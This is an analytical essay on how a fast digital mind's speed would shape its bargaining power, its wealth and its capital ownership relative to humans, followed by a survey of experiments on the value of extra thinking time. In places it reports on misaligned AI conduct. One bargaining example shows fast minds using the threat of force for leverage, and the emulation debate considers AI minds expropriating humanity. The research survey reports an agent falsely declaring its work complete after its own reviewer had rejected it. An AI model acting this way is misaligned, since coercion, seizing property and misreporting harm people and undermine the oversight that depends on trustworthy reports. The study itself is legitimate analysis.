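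Rubinstein's model assumes that players take turns making offers. Smith (1998), in *Rethinking Bargaining Theory*, reports that models by Perry and Reny, Sákovics, and Stahl (all 1993) let players choose when to make offers. If players can react instantly but must wait a fixed time between offers, Rubinstein's division is still the only equilibrium. A fast mind would gain little from its quick reactions under that rule, but the result doesn't cover a mind that can make offers without waiting.

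Smith's own model, in an unfinished draft, removes the advantage of the player whose turn it is to speak. He argues that if making an offer were an advantage, negotiators would compete to make one. In his model, each side would prefer the other to end the silence, and whoever makes an offer gives up all the benefit of ending it. A bargainer can gain strength by refusing to talk. This kind of contest might suit a mind that could switch itself off until the other side spoke, but it would be miserable for one that had to stay awake.

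A deadline gives speed a clearer advantage. Suppose the two sides must agree by midnight, and the human needs a day to prepare a counter-offer but can accept immediately. At eleven, the fast mind can demand nearly everything, because the human has no time to counter and any share is better than none. The human could reverse this only by making an offer in the last minute and a half, when even the fast mind would have no time to counter. If nothing else causes delay, both sides foresee this and agree earlier on roughly the same terms.

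Wittbrodt's *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (2025) shows how this advantage can disappear if the slower side does not know how much time remains. In the basic model, one side makes all the offers and can ask for either three-quarters of the pie or half. A well-informed respondent always accepts a quarter. One that has lost track of the date might refuse it even on the last day, because it thinks a better offer could still come. In one equilibrium, the proposer therefore offers half every time. In another, it usually asks for three-quarters but may offer half at the end, and one deal in three does not happen immediately. There is also still an equilibrium in which the proposer always asks for three-quarters. Wittbrodt suggests that organisations can be forgetful in this way when different people handle a case at different stages, as in a prosecutor's office or a corporate merger. A disorganised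 ministry might therefore be hard to rush, although it would also miss some deals it wanted.

### Commitment

If player 1 could commit itself to accepting nothing below 80%, player 2's best option would be to take the remaining 20%. The economist Thomas Schelling made this kind of commitment central to the study of bargaining, but he doubted that people could often make one. Binmore and colleagues share this doubt. A player whose ultimatum is ignored will usually prefer to keep negotiating.

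A commitment is more believable if the side that made it would lose something by breaking it. Muthoo gives the example of a government that makes public promises before trade talks, so that any concession will anger its voters. The more it would lose by going back on its word, the stronger its bargaining position. Dutta (2023) models the same idea by letting each side's demands determine the loss from conceding. When that loss becomes very large, the model predicts a single division, the Kalai solution, which splits the gains in a fixed proportion.

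Speed could matter because the first side to commit leaves the other to choose between accepting and having no deal, and a fast mind could usually commit first. However, a commitment has no effect on someone who hasn't heard of it. Suppose the fast mind binds itself at nine o'clock to accept no less than 70%, and at ten a human minister who hasn't read the message promises voters at least 60%. The two promises are incompatible, and Muthoo notes that commitments like these can cause harmful delay or prevent agreement. Committing first would help the fast mind only once the minister had read the message, and by then the minister might already have made the promise.

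The outcome also depends on when a player can walk away. In the face-to-face version that Binmore and colleagues use, a player can leave only after hearing and refusing an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to save the deal. Shaked studied a version meant for markets in which traders make binding deals quickly by telephone. There, a player can leave as soon as the other refuses an offer, and can therefore present that offer as final. The other side believes this in only some equilibria. Fast electronic negotiation is closer to Shaked's version, so take-it-or-leave-it offers may work more often there, but the theory does not predict when people will believe them.

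### Imposing a settlement by force

In these models, neither side can get anything from the other without its consent, except by making it impatient. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power* (Powell 1996) drops this restriction. Two players already divide a continuing flow of benefits and alternate offers to redivide it. A player considering an offer can also try to impose a settlement by force. One player then wins everything with probability *p*, the other with probability 1 − *p*, and both incur a cost. Each knows its own cost but can only estimate the other's. The force can be military, legal or political, such as a war, a lawsuit, or a party bringing down a coalition government.

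Powell calls a player dissatisfied if it would prefer a settlement imposed by force to what it would get from bargaining if force were not an option. Because force is costly, at most one side can be dissatisfied. The other side makes the take-it-or-leave-it offer that is best for itself, given what it knows. The dissatisfied player either accepts the offer or uses force, and does not make a counter-offer, however patient it is. If neither side is dissatisfied, the possibility of force does not affect the terms.

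Suppose, for example, that humans and a group of fast minds share a resource equally, and that the fast minds' ability to act before humans react gives them a 70% chance of winning all of it by force. A fight would cause the humans losses equal to 10% of the resource's value. The fast minds' losses would be between 5% and 25%, and the humans consider every figure in that range equally likely. Fighting is therefore worth between 45% and 65% of the resource to the fast minds. The humans could ensure peace by offering 65%, but they do better on average by offering 62.5%, which leaves a one in eight chance that the fast minds refuse and fight. If the fast minds accept, their ability to use force has raised their share from 50% to 62.5% without a fight.

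If the two sides are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about average gains, Powell finds that the chance of force never falls as the gap widens between the expected results of force and of bargaining alone. The chance is zero when the two results are the same. In the example, there would be no risk of force if the fast minds' chance of winning were 55% or less, since even with the smallest losses from fighting, they would get no more than the half they already had. Neither an equal balance of power nor an overwhelming advantage is therefore always safest. The danger arises when power shifts before the terms do, which could happen if speed increased rapidly and a legislature was slow to agree to new terms.

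The human side might also be the dissatisfied one. If people owned the computers and could switch off the fast minds with little loss to themselves, the probability *p* would favour the humans, and the minds would have to make the offers that kept the peace. Powell's model requires an estimate of who would win and what each side would lose by fighting, regardless of which side is faster. A fast mind's chances could differ greatly between a dispute over a computer network and one over a power station.

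Powell's players can use force, but the game ends when they do. In many disputes the sides can hurt or help each other repeatedly while talks continue. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, let the players' actions during each disagreement determine their payoffs while they wait, and find that the game can then have many equilibria. Speed might matter a good deal in such a game, because a fast mind could take many more actions between offers, such as moving its work to other computers or continuing to use a resource under negotiation. But with several possible equilibria, knowing the players' speed and patience would not be enough to predict the result.

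### What the bargaining models leave out

In these models, both sides can already work out the best offer. Nash assumed that the bargainers were "equal in bargaining skill", and Binmore and colleagues follow him. They explicitly exclude questions such as how bargainers could improve their skills or find out which agreements are possible. Yet doing these things may be the best use a fast mind could make of a thousand subjective hours between offers. In the models, its speed affects only when the next offer arrives, not how good it is.

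In practice, a contract has many clauses, and the two sides have to search for a good combination. A supply contract with 20 clauses and three plausible versions of each could take about 3.5 billion forms, of which a human team might seriously consider a few dozen. A fast mind could examine far more and might find one that was better for both sides than any the humans had considered. The humans could then gain from the other side's speed even if they received less than half of the improvement.

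The fast side might also find clauses whose value the humans did not notice. If the humans believe a deal is worth $100 million and accept $50 million, but one clause brings the fast side another $40 million, the humans have received 36% of the real $140 million while believing they got half. None of the formulas account for this, because they all assume that both sides know the deal's total value. The humans could ask for more time, but that would help only if someone on their side knew which clause to reread.

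The models also assume that people will accept a very small share when refusing would leave them with less. Many people would turn down 0.1% of a pie out of anger or pride, and a fast mind that expected this would have to offer more. Laboratory tests with real negotiators are a better guide to such reactions than these equations.

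## Economic models of fast minds in calendar time

Each side's wealth after many deals depends on its earnings, its savings and the return on those savings, and speed affects these in different ways. A fast mind can do far more paid work in a day than a slow one, but it earns no more interest on the same loan, because borrowers pay for the calendar time they keep the money.

### Wages and interest

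Suppose employers pay $50,000 for work that takes a person a year. A mind with speedup *s* can do that much work *s* times in a calendar year, so it earns $50,000 per subjective year at any speed. A sum *K* invested at a calendar interest rate *i* earns *iK* per calendar year, which is *iK*/*s* per subjective year for that mind. A worker at human speed with $1 million invested at 5% earns $50,000 a year in wages and $50,000 in interest. A mind at *s* = 1,000 with the same investment earns $50,000 in wages per subjective year but only $50 in interest.

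While wages are this high, the fast mind hardly needs interest. If its hardware costs $10,000 per subjective year, it can save $40,000 per subjective year and reach a million dollars after 25 subjective years, or about nine calendar days. Once both owners stop working, the slow one has the advantage, because at 5% a sum doubles in about 14 calendar years, which the fast mind experiences as 14,000 years.

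In *If Uploads Come First*, an early essay on emulations, Hanson (1994) noted that interest rates would seem lower to a fast mind, making investing less attractive to it. He added that if communities of fast minds could increase their wealth in proportion to their speed, market interest rates would rise with that speed, and slower people would be much more tempted to save.

Hanson's later work assumes an economy that doubles every month. If savings grow as quickly as the economy, they double in about 83 subjective years for a mind at *s* = 1,000. In a talk, Hanson rounds this to a century and remarks that the world would seem to change more slowly to such a mind than ours does to us. He says the growth would come largely from factories that could make workers as quickly as they make machines, and that running emulations faster should not much increase it.

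### Living on investments

A mind that lives on its investments has to pay for its hardware every year. If the hardware costs *c* a year at human speed, and the cost rises in proportion to speed, a mind running at *s* times human speed pays *s·c* a year. To pay this forever at interest rate *i*, it needs an endowment of *s·c*/*i*. The table uses *c* = $10,000 and treats monthly doubling as a continuous interest rate of about 832% a year.

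| Speedup (*s*) | Subjective time for savings to double at 5% | The same, with monthly doubling | Endowment needed at 5% | The same, with monthly doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 years | 1 month | $200,000 | $1,200 |
| 10 | 140 years | 10 months | $2 million | $12,000 |
| 1,000 | 14,000 years | 83 years | $200 million | $1.2 million |
| 1,000,000 | 14 million years | 83,000 years | $200 billion | $1.2 billion |

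These endowments would be smaller if hardware became cheaper, as Hanson expects in *Variations*, a chapter of his book. If the rent falls at a rate *h* per year, the endowment is *s·c*/(*i* + *h*), so a 5% yearly fall would halve the amounts in the fourth column. A fast mind would still need a thousand times as much as one at human speed.

A mind without such an endowment can spend its capital. At *s* = 1,000, the $200,000 that supports a human-speed mind indefinitely lasts 20 subjective years, which is about a week of calendar time. Interest adds almost nothing in that week.

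An emulation can retire more cheaply by running more slowly. In his talk, Hanson says that one that retires at 1% of its working speed pays only 1% as much. An emulation that retired at a hundredth of human speed would need about $2,000 invested at 5%, plus the cost of storing its memory. Each of its subjective years would take a calendar century, during which any untouched savings would grow more than a hundredfold.

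Storage costs limit how far it is worth slowing a mind down, because even a very slow mind has to pay for its memory. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, reports that Hanson's middle estimate for the slowest worthwhile speed is a tenth of a billionth of human speed. A mind running at that speed since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year by now. Hanson also warns that slow retirees, like biological humans, are vulnerable to instability in the civilisation around them. If the era of emulations lasted two calendar years, a retiree at a hundredth of human speed would experience about a week of it.

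Anything priced by calendar time is cheap for a fast mind. At *s* = 1,000, storage at $1,000 a year costs the mind one dollar per subjective year, and a field that rents for $10,000 a year costs it ten dollars. The land under its own computer is an exception, because a faster mind needs more hardware and therefore more floor space. Fixed-term contracts are cheap in the same way, but they can also commit the mind for a long subjective time. A one-year lease gives it a thousand subjective years of secure tenure, but a one-year contract to supply legal advice at a fixed price binds it for the same thousand years.

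### Wages when workers can be copied

The fast mind that saved a million dollars in nine days was earning a human wage for each unit of work. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson explains why that wage would not last. He imagines an emulated contract lawyer who doesn't care whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, and she agrees if the copy's wages would make its life worth living. The copy can start with no money, because it can borrow to buy its hardware and repay the loan from its earnings.

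If even a few lawyers reason like this and nobody stops them, they keep making copies until wages fall to about the lowest that any of them will accept. Many other lawyers then lose their jobs, even though there is more legal work than before, and a large share of all contract lawyers are copies of one person.

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* expresses the same pressure in an equation. If output depends on labour *L* and capital *K*, with exponents *a* and *b* between zero and one, the wage is proportional to

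*K*ᵇ *L*ᵃ⁻¹.

The exponent on labour is negative, so adding labour lowers wages unless capital or technology grows to match. With *a* = 2/3 and *b* = 1/3, a thousandfold increase in labour cuts the wage to a tenth, and a thousandfold increase in capital would restore it. In this equation, a mind working at *s* = 1,000 counts as a thousand workers. Speeding up existing workers therefore lowers the pay for each unit of work just as copying them does, at least where one kind of labour can replace the other.

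Hanson expects competition to bring wages to within about a factor of four of hardware cost, which may still leave workers something to save. If the wage is *v* times the hardware cost, a worker with no other expenses saves (*v* − 1)*c* per subjective year. It needs *q·c*/*i* to retire at speed *q*, so it must work for *q*/(*i*(*v* − 1)) subjective years. With a wage four times its hardware cost and interest at 5%, retiring at *s* = 1,000 would take about 6,700 subjective years, far longer than the few centuries Hanson allows for a career. Retiring at human speed would take less than seven. Even with a wage only a tenth above its hardware cost, the worker could retire at a hundredth of human speed after two subjective years, if storage costs were negligible.

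So poorly paid fast minds could become capital owners, but mostly slow ones. Whether they would choose to save depends on their patience.

### Patience and the ownership of capital

Aadland and Shaffer (2010), in *Time Compression*, put subjective time into an economic model of saving. They multiply each future interval by a factor for how long it seems, and then discount it in the usual way. They studied ageing humans, and they review studies in which people perceive an hour as lasting 40 to 55 minutes. For a fast mind, the factor would be *s*. A mind that discounts the future at 5% per subjective year has a discount rate of 5,000% per calendar year at *s* = 1,000. In their model, people keep to their plans while the factor is constant, but abandon earlier plans if it changes with age. A mind that judged the whole future by its current speed would also abandon earlier plans whenever its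 speed changed.

Frank Ramsey conjectured that a society would eventually divide into patient households that own all the capital and impatient ones that own none. Becker (1980) modelled this idea in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*. In the model, a household saves when the interest rate is above its own discount rate and spends its capital when the rate is below it. Saving adds to the stock of capital, which makes each further unit less productive and pushes interest down. Interest stops falling when it reaches the lowest discount rate, which belongs to the most patient household. Every other household then spends its capital until it has only its wages.

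In *On Ramsey's conjecture* (2013), Mitra and Sorger prove that in a one-sector economy where households cannot borrow, the most patient household owns all the capital after a finite time. Hayashi explains that even with a constant interest rate, households generally split into a class whose wealth shrinks towards nothing or subsistence and a class whose wealth grows without limit.

Suppose the households are biological humans and minds at *s* = 1,000, both with a discount rate of 5% per year of their own time. Interest settles at 5% per calendar year, a rate at which humans are content to hold their capital but fast minds spend theirs until they have none. If the benefit of spending rises with its logarithm, a common assumption in economics, an owner with no wages spends a share of its wealth each year equal to its discount rate. A human would spend 5% per calendar year, which is just the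 interest. A fast mind would spend 5% per year of its own time, so half its fortune would be gone in five calendar days. Those days are 14 years of its own time, so the spending need not feel reckless.

On these assumptions, slowness is an advantage in owning things, which favors humans over faster minds. But the most patient owners have the greatest advantage, however few of them there are, and humans would not be the slowest minds. A retired emulation running at a hundredth of human speed would have a calendar discount rate of only 0.05%. With logarithmic benefits, its wealth relative to a human's would double about every 14 calendar years, so if it began with a thousandth of the humans' capital, it would match them in about 140 years.

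A fast mind might also be patient in calendar time. An AI system that manages a fund may be only as impatient as its owners make it. If it discounted the future at 4% per calendar year and humans did so at 5%, it would need about 700 years to make up the same thousandfold gap, so humans would have plenty of time to notice.

Hanson's economy is much less favourable to them. At 832% interest, any mind with a discount rate of 5% per subjective year wants to save if its speedup is below about 166. At *s* = 1,000, the mind would save if its subjective discount rate were below 0.83%, and Hanson argues that competition would produce minds with rates that low. Lineages that made more copies than they could support would lose wealth in the long run, as would those that made too few. Lineages that sought the highest long-term return on their money, copies and skills would replace both. *Variations*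 likewise predicts that the top few clans, groups of copies of the same person, would slowly come to own a larger fraction of capital.

The Ramsey result also depends on conditions that a society of fast minds might not meet: discount rates stay fixed, households plan for an unlimited future, everyone can earn the same return, and property is secure. An emulation that expects to retire will save even at zero interest, and a billion workers with retirement accounts would together own a great deal. If impatient minds could borrow against future wages, they might end up owing more than they own, with most of their earnings going to creditors.

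Copying also breaks the assumption that the set of households is fixed. Bouché and Pakhnin, in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, study an economy that new people keep entering with no capital and no inheritance, which is close to the position of a new copy. Either the most patient still own everything, or less patient people hold some capital too. The second outcome is possible because existing owners must keep saving to provide for the newcomers, and they do so only if the interest rate stays above the lowest discount rate in the economy. The interest rate may then be high enough that the next most patient group also saves.

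### Biological humans as owners

Hanson expects humans to lose their jobs to emulations almost all at once. He thinks they could still live well, because in his scenario they initially own all the capital, which doubles every month along with the economy. A person with $10,000 invested would have about $41 million after a year. Emulations would also have little desire for the humans' land, since they would benefit from crowding into a few dense cities.

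The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, thinks this prospect is much brighter than Hanson makes it sound. In a 2016 review for Econlib, he objects to Hanson's description of humans as marginalised. If subsistence farmers owned 90% of the industrial world's assets, he says, nobody would call them marginalised, even if none of them ever ran a company. On this view, emulations would dominate humans no more than ordinary workers dominate shareholders. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that humans could for a while own most of the emulations' world and direct how its spare resources were used. He said he had used gloomier words because people who heard his talks disliked the idea of humans no longer being at the centre of events.

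Ownership does not guarantee control, though. When a reader of Caplan's review suggested that humans would control emulations from the beginning, Hanson replied by asking how much control stockholders have over public companies today. Speed would weaken that control further. Managers running at *s* = 1,000 would experience a thousand years between annual meetings, so human shareholders would be voting on decisions made up to a thousand subjective years earlier.

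The humans' income also depends on how fast the economy grows, and Caplan considers the idea that it would double every month the craziest claim in the book. He would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's present growth rate, because he thinks such fast growth would meet an accelerating series of bottlenecks, from zoning rules to scarce materials. Hanson replied that one could have raised the same objection before farming or industry began, and that people eventually overcame the obstacles. In his rejoinder, also on Econlib, Caplan put the chance of monthly doubling, given emulations, at no more than one in a million.

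This dispute matters to humans without wages because the growth rate determines how much savings they need. Living on $20,000 a year takes $400,000 at 5% interest but only about $2,400 if savings double every month. If Caplan is right about growth, far fewer people own enough to retire. However, the bottlenecks that slow growth would also slow the building of hardware for copies, so humans might keep their jobs for longer. Humans would fare worst if there were already a lot of spare computing power when emulations arrived, because wages could then collapse before returns on capital made up for the loss.

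### Dilution and bad advice

Hanson expects humans' total wealth to rise quickly while their share of all wealth falls. The share matters because some things people want are in fixed supply. A human who is 64 times richer can buy 64 times as much bread if its price stays the same, but not 64 times as much coastline if everyone else has become 4,096 times richer.

If the economy doubled every month and human investments doubled only every two months, humans who began with all the wealth would own 1/64 of it, or about 1.6%, after a year, even if nobody took anything from them. Their investments could grow more slowly than the economy because the best new firms belonged to the emulations that founded them, or because old firms issued new shares to their fast managers.

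Even a small monthly loss is serious at these growth rates. If human investments grew as fast as the economy but lost 5% of their value each month to fees and mistakes, humans' share would fall to about 54% of its starting level in one year and 29% in two. Humans would still be over 2,000 times richer after the first year, so they might not look closely at the fees.

They would have difficulty checking. A person who reviewed a portfolio once a month would see the results of 83 subjective years of business by minds at *s* = 1,000. Humans would need fast delegates to manage their money, and would have trouble telling poor advice from bad luck. An index fund would require less of the adviser, but only if it could buy into new firms soon enough and on the same terms as other investors. Hanson raises a similar worry about emulations that retire to slower speeds, which might not watch closely enough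 to know whether their care home was keeping its promises.

Humans would make some of the mistakes themselves. Hanson advises people to spread their assets and even to sell shares of their future wages while those are still worth something. He notes that tax laws encourage people to put much of their wealth into a single house, and that those who fail to diversify may later demand that politicians repair the damage.

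### Expropriation

All of this assumes that humans keep legal title to their property. Hanson hopes they will, because we rarely kill retirees or steal from them even though they no longer work. Many people are fond of particular retirees, and seizing their savings would threaten the legal and financial institutions that everyone else relies on. He makes the same argument about short people, who could presumably kill all the tall people but might then worry that another group would be next. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, so he recommends letting emulations live, work and borrow alongside humans.

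Caplan replies that if each generation of emulations has only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, and many generations pass in a calendar year, the chance per calendar year is about 40%. After *n* generations the chance is 1 − 0.995ⁿ, which reaches 40% at about 102 generations. At *s* = 1,000, fitting that many generations into a calendar year would make each less than ten subjective years long. With 25-year generations, the chance is about 18% in one calendar year and 33% in two. If a generation lasts as long as a century-long career, the chance is about 5% in one year and 10% in two.

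The calculation assumes that the risk is the same in each generation. The risk might fall as customs of respecting human property became established, or it might rise, as Caplan argues in a short summary for Econlib. He thinks emulations would develop a separate identity and social network within a few of their own generations, and would face a small, rich group of humans who contributed nothing to the economy. How soon the danger would arrive in calendar time also depends on its cause. The emulations' politics and loyalties would change in subjective time, but a war over physical territory would need vehicles and weapons that take calendar time to build.

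Hanson did not dispute the arithmetic in his answer. He said he had offered "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee, and that he could say little about what would follow the year or two his book describes. Caplan asked him again whether the calculation was wrong and, if so, why.

Caplan does not expect the expropriation. He thinks people would copy only the most docile workers and remain in charge of them. According to *Caplan Debate Status* on Overcoming Bias, he expects emulations to start out as slaves, because humans would control which brains to copy and few would regard the copies as people. Hanson replies that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would have to be either victims or volunteers who expected decent treatment. He also thinks slavery would bring little profit when free workers cost hardly more than their upkeep, and that treating emulations as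 property would give them a reason to revolt.

The comparison with retirees is weaker for humans than for retired emulations, because a working emulation expects to retire one day but never to become human. Still, if many emulations retired to slower speeds and lived on their savings, workers would have a personal interest in laws that protect slow owners from fast ones. These retirees would reduce humans' share of wealth but might make that share safer, unless the law came to distinguish between humans and retired emulations.

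Taking the humans' wealth might require very little force. Many of their assets would be shares and loans, which are entries in records that fast minds would probably maintain. *Keeping capital is the challenge* observes that savers today rely on the law and large financial institutions to protect their holdings, and argues that powerful AI threatens lifelong plans that depend on this protection. A special tax on idle capital could take as much as a revolt would, while leaving the records and courts working for everyone else.

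### People who start with nothing

People with no capital gain nothing from an economy that doubles every month. Hanson says that many people own little besides their ability to work, and that without insurance or some arrangement for sharing, they would run out of money and starve. He thinks some places would make such arrangements in time and others would not, as in the past.

The amounts needed could be small if people acted early. If the owners gave 1% of all capital to those who had none, and that share doubled every month, after a year it would be worth about 41 times all the capital that existed at the start. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson suggests taxing emulations and their copies and giving the proceeds to people who would otherwise lose. He concedes in a footnote that, counted per copy, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich. He also doubts that politicians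 would identify the losers correctly.

Governments might not try very hard to help people who lose their jobs to emulations. *The Intelligence Curse* argues that states and companies lose their incentive to care about ordinary people once they no longer need those people's labour. The argument applies most strongly to people without capital, since a government that wanted investment would still have some reason to please owners. People without capital would also have the least time to wait for help. Someone with a month's savings would have to persuade a legislature to act within that month, and the economy they wanted it to tax would double in size over the same period.

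## Experiments on what extra thinking time buys

The bargaining models assume that both sides can already work out the best offer, so in these models a fast mind gains nothing from having more time to think between offers. The actual value of that time depends on how quickly decisions improve with more thinking. Researchers can measure this by giving the same player, program or AI agent different amounts of time for the same task. A speedup of 1,000 gives about ten doublings of thinking time (2^10 = 1,024).

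### Chess and Hex programs

Chess players use the Elo scale, on which the gap between two ratings predicts the result. If one player's rating is *d* points higher, that player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%.

*Time odds matches* (rebel13.nl, 2021) tested chess programs against copies of themselves that had twice as long to think. The table shows how many rating points the programs gained each time the average time per move doubled.

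| Program, strongest first | 1 to 2 seconds | 2 to 4 seconds | 4 to 8 seconds | 8 to 16 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 14 | 38 | 35 | 15 | 24 |
| Komodo Dragon 2.5 | 52 | 43 | 35 | 24 |
| Stockfish 11 | 88 | 81 | 74 | 54 |
| Fruit 2.1 | 121 | 114 | 124 | 112 |

The strongest programs gained least, and their gains mostly shrank with each doubling of thinking time, though Stockfish 14's rose from 15 to 24, which may well be chance. Given two seconds a move against an opponent's one, Stockfish 14 scored 55.4%, winning about 13% of the games, losing about 3% and drawing 84%. This advantage is small in one game, but over a hundred games the side with more time would almost certainly finish ahead. A fast mind with a slight edge in deliberation might likewise gain little from any one dispute but a lot over hundreds.

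The gains from extra thinking time in chess shrink, perhaps because more thought finds few better moves, or perhaps because the better moves are not enough to turn a draw into a win. In the forum post *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, Blass guesses that programs would gain more from speed in a version of chess without draws.

Hex is a game without draws in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 programs to play it on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The programs combined a neural network with a search of possible future moves, and learned by playing against themselves. Over a wide middle range, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 rating points, so a program trained with twice its opponent's compute won roughly two-thirds of the time. The gains continued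 until the programs played perfectly. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that other researchers found similar scaling with training compute in Connect Four and Pentago.

Jones also varied how much the finished programs searched before each move, which is closer to giving a mind more time. Search could partly replace training. A program with ten times the training needed about a fifteenth of the search to play equally well. Together these figures imply that each doubling of search added about 130 points in the middle range. But for any one trained program, the benefit eventually levelled off.

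Jones compares the training results to a lottery in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computing, and the highest number wins. A player with *k* times as many draws as its opponent wins with probability *k*/(*k* + 1), which is two-thirds for *k* = 2. He says the resemblance may be a coincidence. If contests of deliberation worked like this, a mind at *s* = 1,000 would beat an equally able human 99.9% of the time.

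### What ten doublings are worth

Each doubling adds a constant 120 rating points in the lottery. A strong chess program gains less, starting at around 50 points per doubling, and its gains shrink. The table covers two cases. In one, each doubling adds as much as the one before. In the other, it adds 80% as much, which is roughly how Komodo Dragon's gains fell.

| Gain from the first doubling | Expected score after one doubling | After ten, with constant gains | After ten, with shrinking gains |
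|---|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 57% | 95% | 78% |
| 120 points | 67% | 99.9% | 96% |

In the first row, constant gains add up to 500 points and shrinking gains to about 223. The fast side would be a clear favourite in both cases, but with shrinking gains it would score 78%. Raising the speedup from a thousand to a million would lift that score only to 81%, because the total gain could never exceed 250 points. With constant gains, the same increase would double the fast side's lead to 1,000 points and make it almost unbeatable.

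Both columns extrapolate far beyond the data. The chess matches covered four doublings, from 1 to 16 seconds a move, while ten doublings would reach 17 minutes a move. The rate at which the gains shrink therefore matters more than the size of the first gain, and it is harder to measure.

### Human players at different speeds

The play of strong human chess players declines surprisingly little when they have less time. Chabris and Hearst (2003) used a chess program to find blunders by top grandmasters, which they generally defined as moves at least 1.5 pawns worse than the program's choice. In classical games, with about three minutes per move, the players made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves. In rapid games, with less than 30 seconds per move, the same players made 6.85. With six times as much time to think, they made about a quarter fewer blunders, or about 11% fewer for each doubling.

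Chabris and Hearst called the difference substantial. Gobet disagrees in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, arguing that a sixfold cut in time should have hurt grandmasters far more if they relied mainly on calculating ahead, so they must rely heavily on recognising familiar patterns. He also points out that the program caught only gross mistakes, whereas top players often lose through an accumulation of small ones. The study also did not measure what extra time is worth against an opponent who lacks it, because both players in each game were equally short of time.

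In a simultaneous exhibition, one player divides their attention among several boards while each opponent keeps thinking. Gobet and Herbert Simon's *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (1996) examined Garry Kasparov's matches against four to eight strong players at once and reported that he played only slightly below his tournament strength. After adding four more matches, Gobet put Kasparov's median performance at 2,682 points, still the level of a strong grandmaster. Kasparov's opponents had much more time to think than he did but gained little from it.

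Skill can outweigh a much larger difference in time. Gobet repeats the psychologist Adriaan de Groot's observation that the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after 15 minutes. The amateur had 180 times as long, or more than seven doublings. According to Collins in *Why Do People Make Mistakes in Chess (or Medicine or Driving)?*, Ashton Anderson and colleagues found that a position's difficulty can predict errors better than either the player's skill or the time available.

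These results suggest that a slow player can partly make up for its lack of speed by preparing beforehand, as the well-trained Hex programs did. But a fast mind can prepare too, and in far less calendar time. Experiments that add time only at the moment of decision may therefore underestimate the value of speed, because the fast side could also use extra time beforehand to become a better player.

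### Open-ended work

Most decisions that matter are less like chess than like engineering or research, where nobody can list the possible moves. In 2024 METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, published RE-Bench, which gave human experts and AI agents the same seven machine-learning engineering tasks. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which cites Stanford's AI Index, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts with a two-hour budget. With 32 hours, the experts scored about twice as high as the agents. (Human attempts lasted eight hours each, so the longer budget meant taking the best of several attempts, not working for 32 hours without a break.)

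The agents worked quickly but gained less from extra time than the humans did. A speedup helps a mind only to the extent that it can use more time. Running these agents 16 times faster would have given them 32 hours of their own work in two hours, but they would still have fallen well short of what the humans achieved in 32.

At the 2025 AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo, an OpenAI model led for most of a ten-hour programming contest on an open-ended problem before Przemysław Dębiak overtook it. In 2026, OpenAI's system easily won the equivalent two-day contest. Dębiak guessed that humans would need at least a few more days to match its score, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

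The system also won the division for problems with exact solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that it took about three hours to solve one unusually hard problem and longer to solve another, after several failed attempts. It usually needed less than an hour for a whole set of earlier contest problems. The extra hours produced answers, but some of the benefit may have come from the additional computing that OpenAI had built the system to use during the contest.

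In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) measured the returns more directly. They gave AI agents 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft or speeding up a database, with time limits of four to 18 hours. A score of 0% means no improvement on the starting solution, and 100% means the estimated best attainable result. They then ran six of the models with limits from 1/128 of the full time upwards, a range of seven doublings.

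OpenAI's two models gained about five percentage points each time the time limit doubled. Anthropic's two gained about two points per doubling at the shortest limits and about ten at the longest, so Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored below OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at short limits, matched it at a quarter of the full time and scored ten points higher at the full time. Two other models gained only about 11 points over the whole range. Even on the same tasks, the gains from each doubling appear to rise for some models, stay constant for others and remain small throughout for others.

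More time did not always mean more thinking. At the longer limits, Anthropic's models spent about half their time waiting for commands to finish. If that waiting could not be shortened, a mind that thought a thousand times faster would complete such a run only about twice as fast.

Cole and colleagues also tested whether several short runs can replace one long run. On five tasks, they gave two models either one run at the full limit or two runs at half the limit, and kept whichever short run did better on the cases the agent could test. The single long run scored 5.7 points higher on average. This suggests that one fast mind would do better than two slow ones with the same total thinking time, at least when each step of the work builds on earlier ones.

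### When more time does not help

AI agents do not always make good use of extra time. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes an agent that tried six approaches to a research problem and ruled out all of them within 14 hours. It had 110 hours left but never changed its approach again. Another agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper. In *ResearchGym* (2026), agents made most of their gains early and typically levelled off after about nine hours, after which they spent much of their effort on retries and repeated experiments.

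Longer time limits have also helped in other tests. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), which tested agents that write training data for other models, raising one agent's limit from 45 minutes to three hours nearly tripled its score, from 0.184 to 0.541. A longer limit can help even when the agent doesn't use the extra time. When Cole and colleagues told Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 that it had eight hours to design an aircraft instead of four, it planned more ambitious work and scored 14 points higher, although most of its runs still finished within four hours.

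Extra time does not always make up for missing information. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) includes a task in which agents estimate redshifts, the stretching of light from distant objects. More time helped only the agents that had some guidance, raising their average score from −0.61 to −0.38. When agents had no extra information about the task, more time lowered their average from −0.43 to −0.71, apparently because they pursued a wrong approach further. With full instructions, every run already matched the reference score, so more time made no difference.

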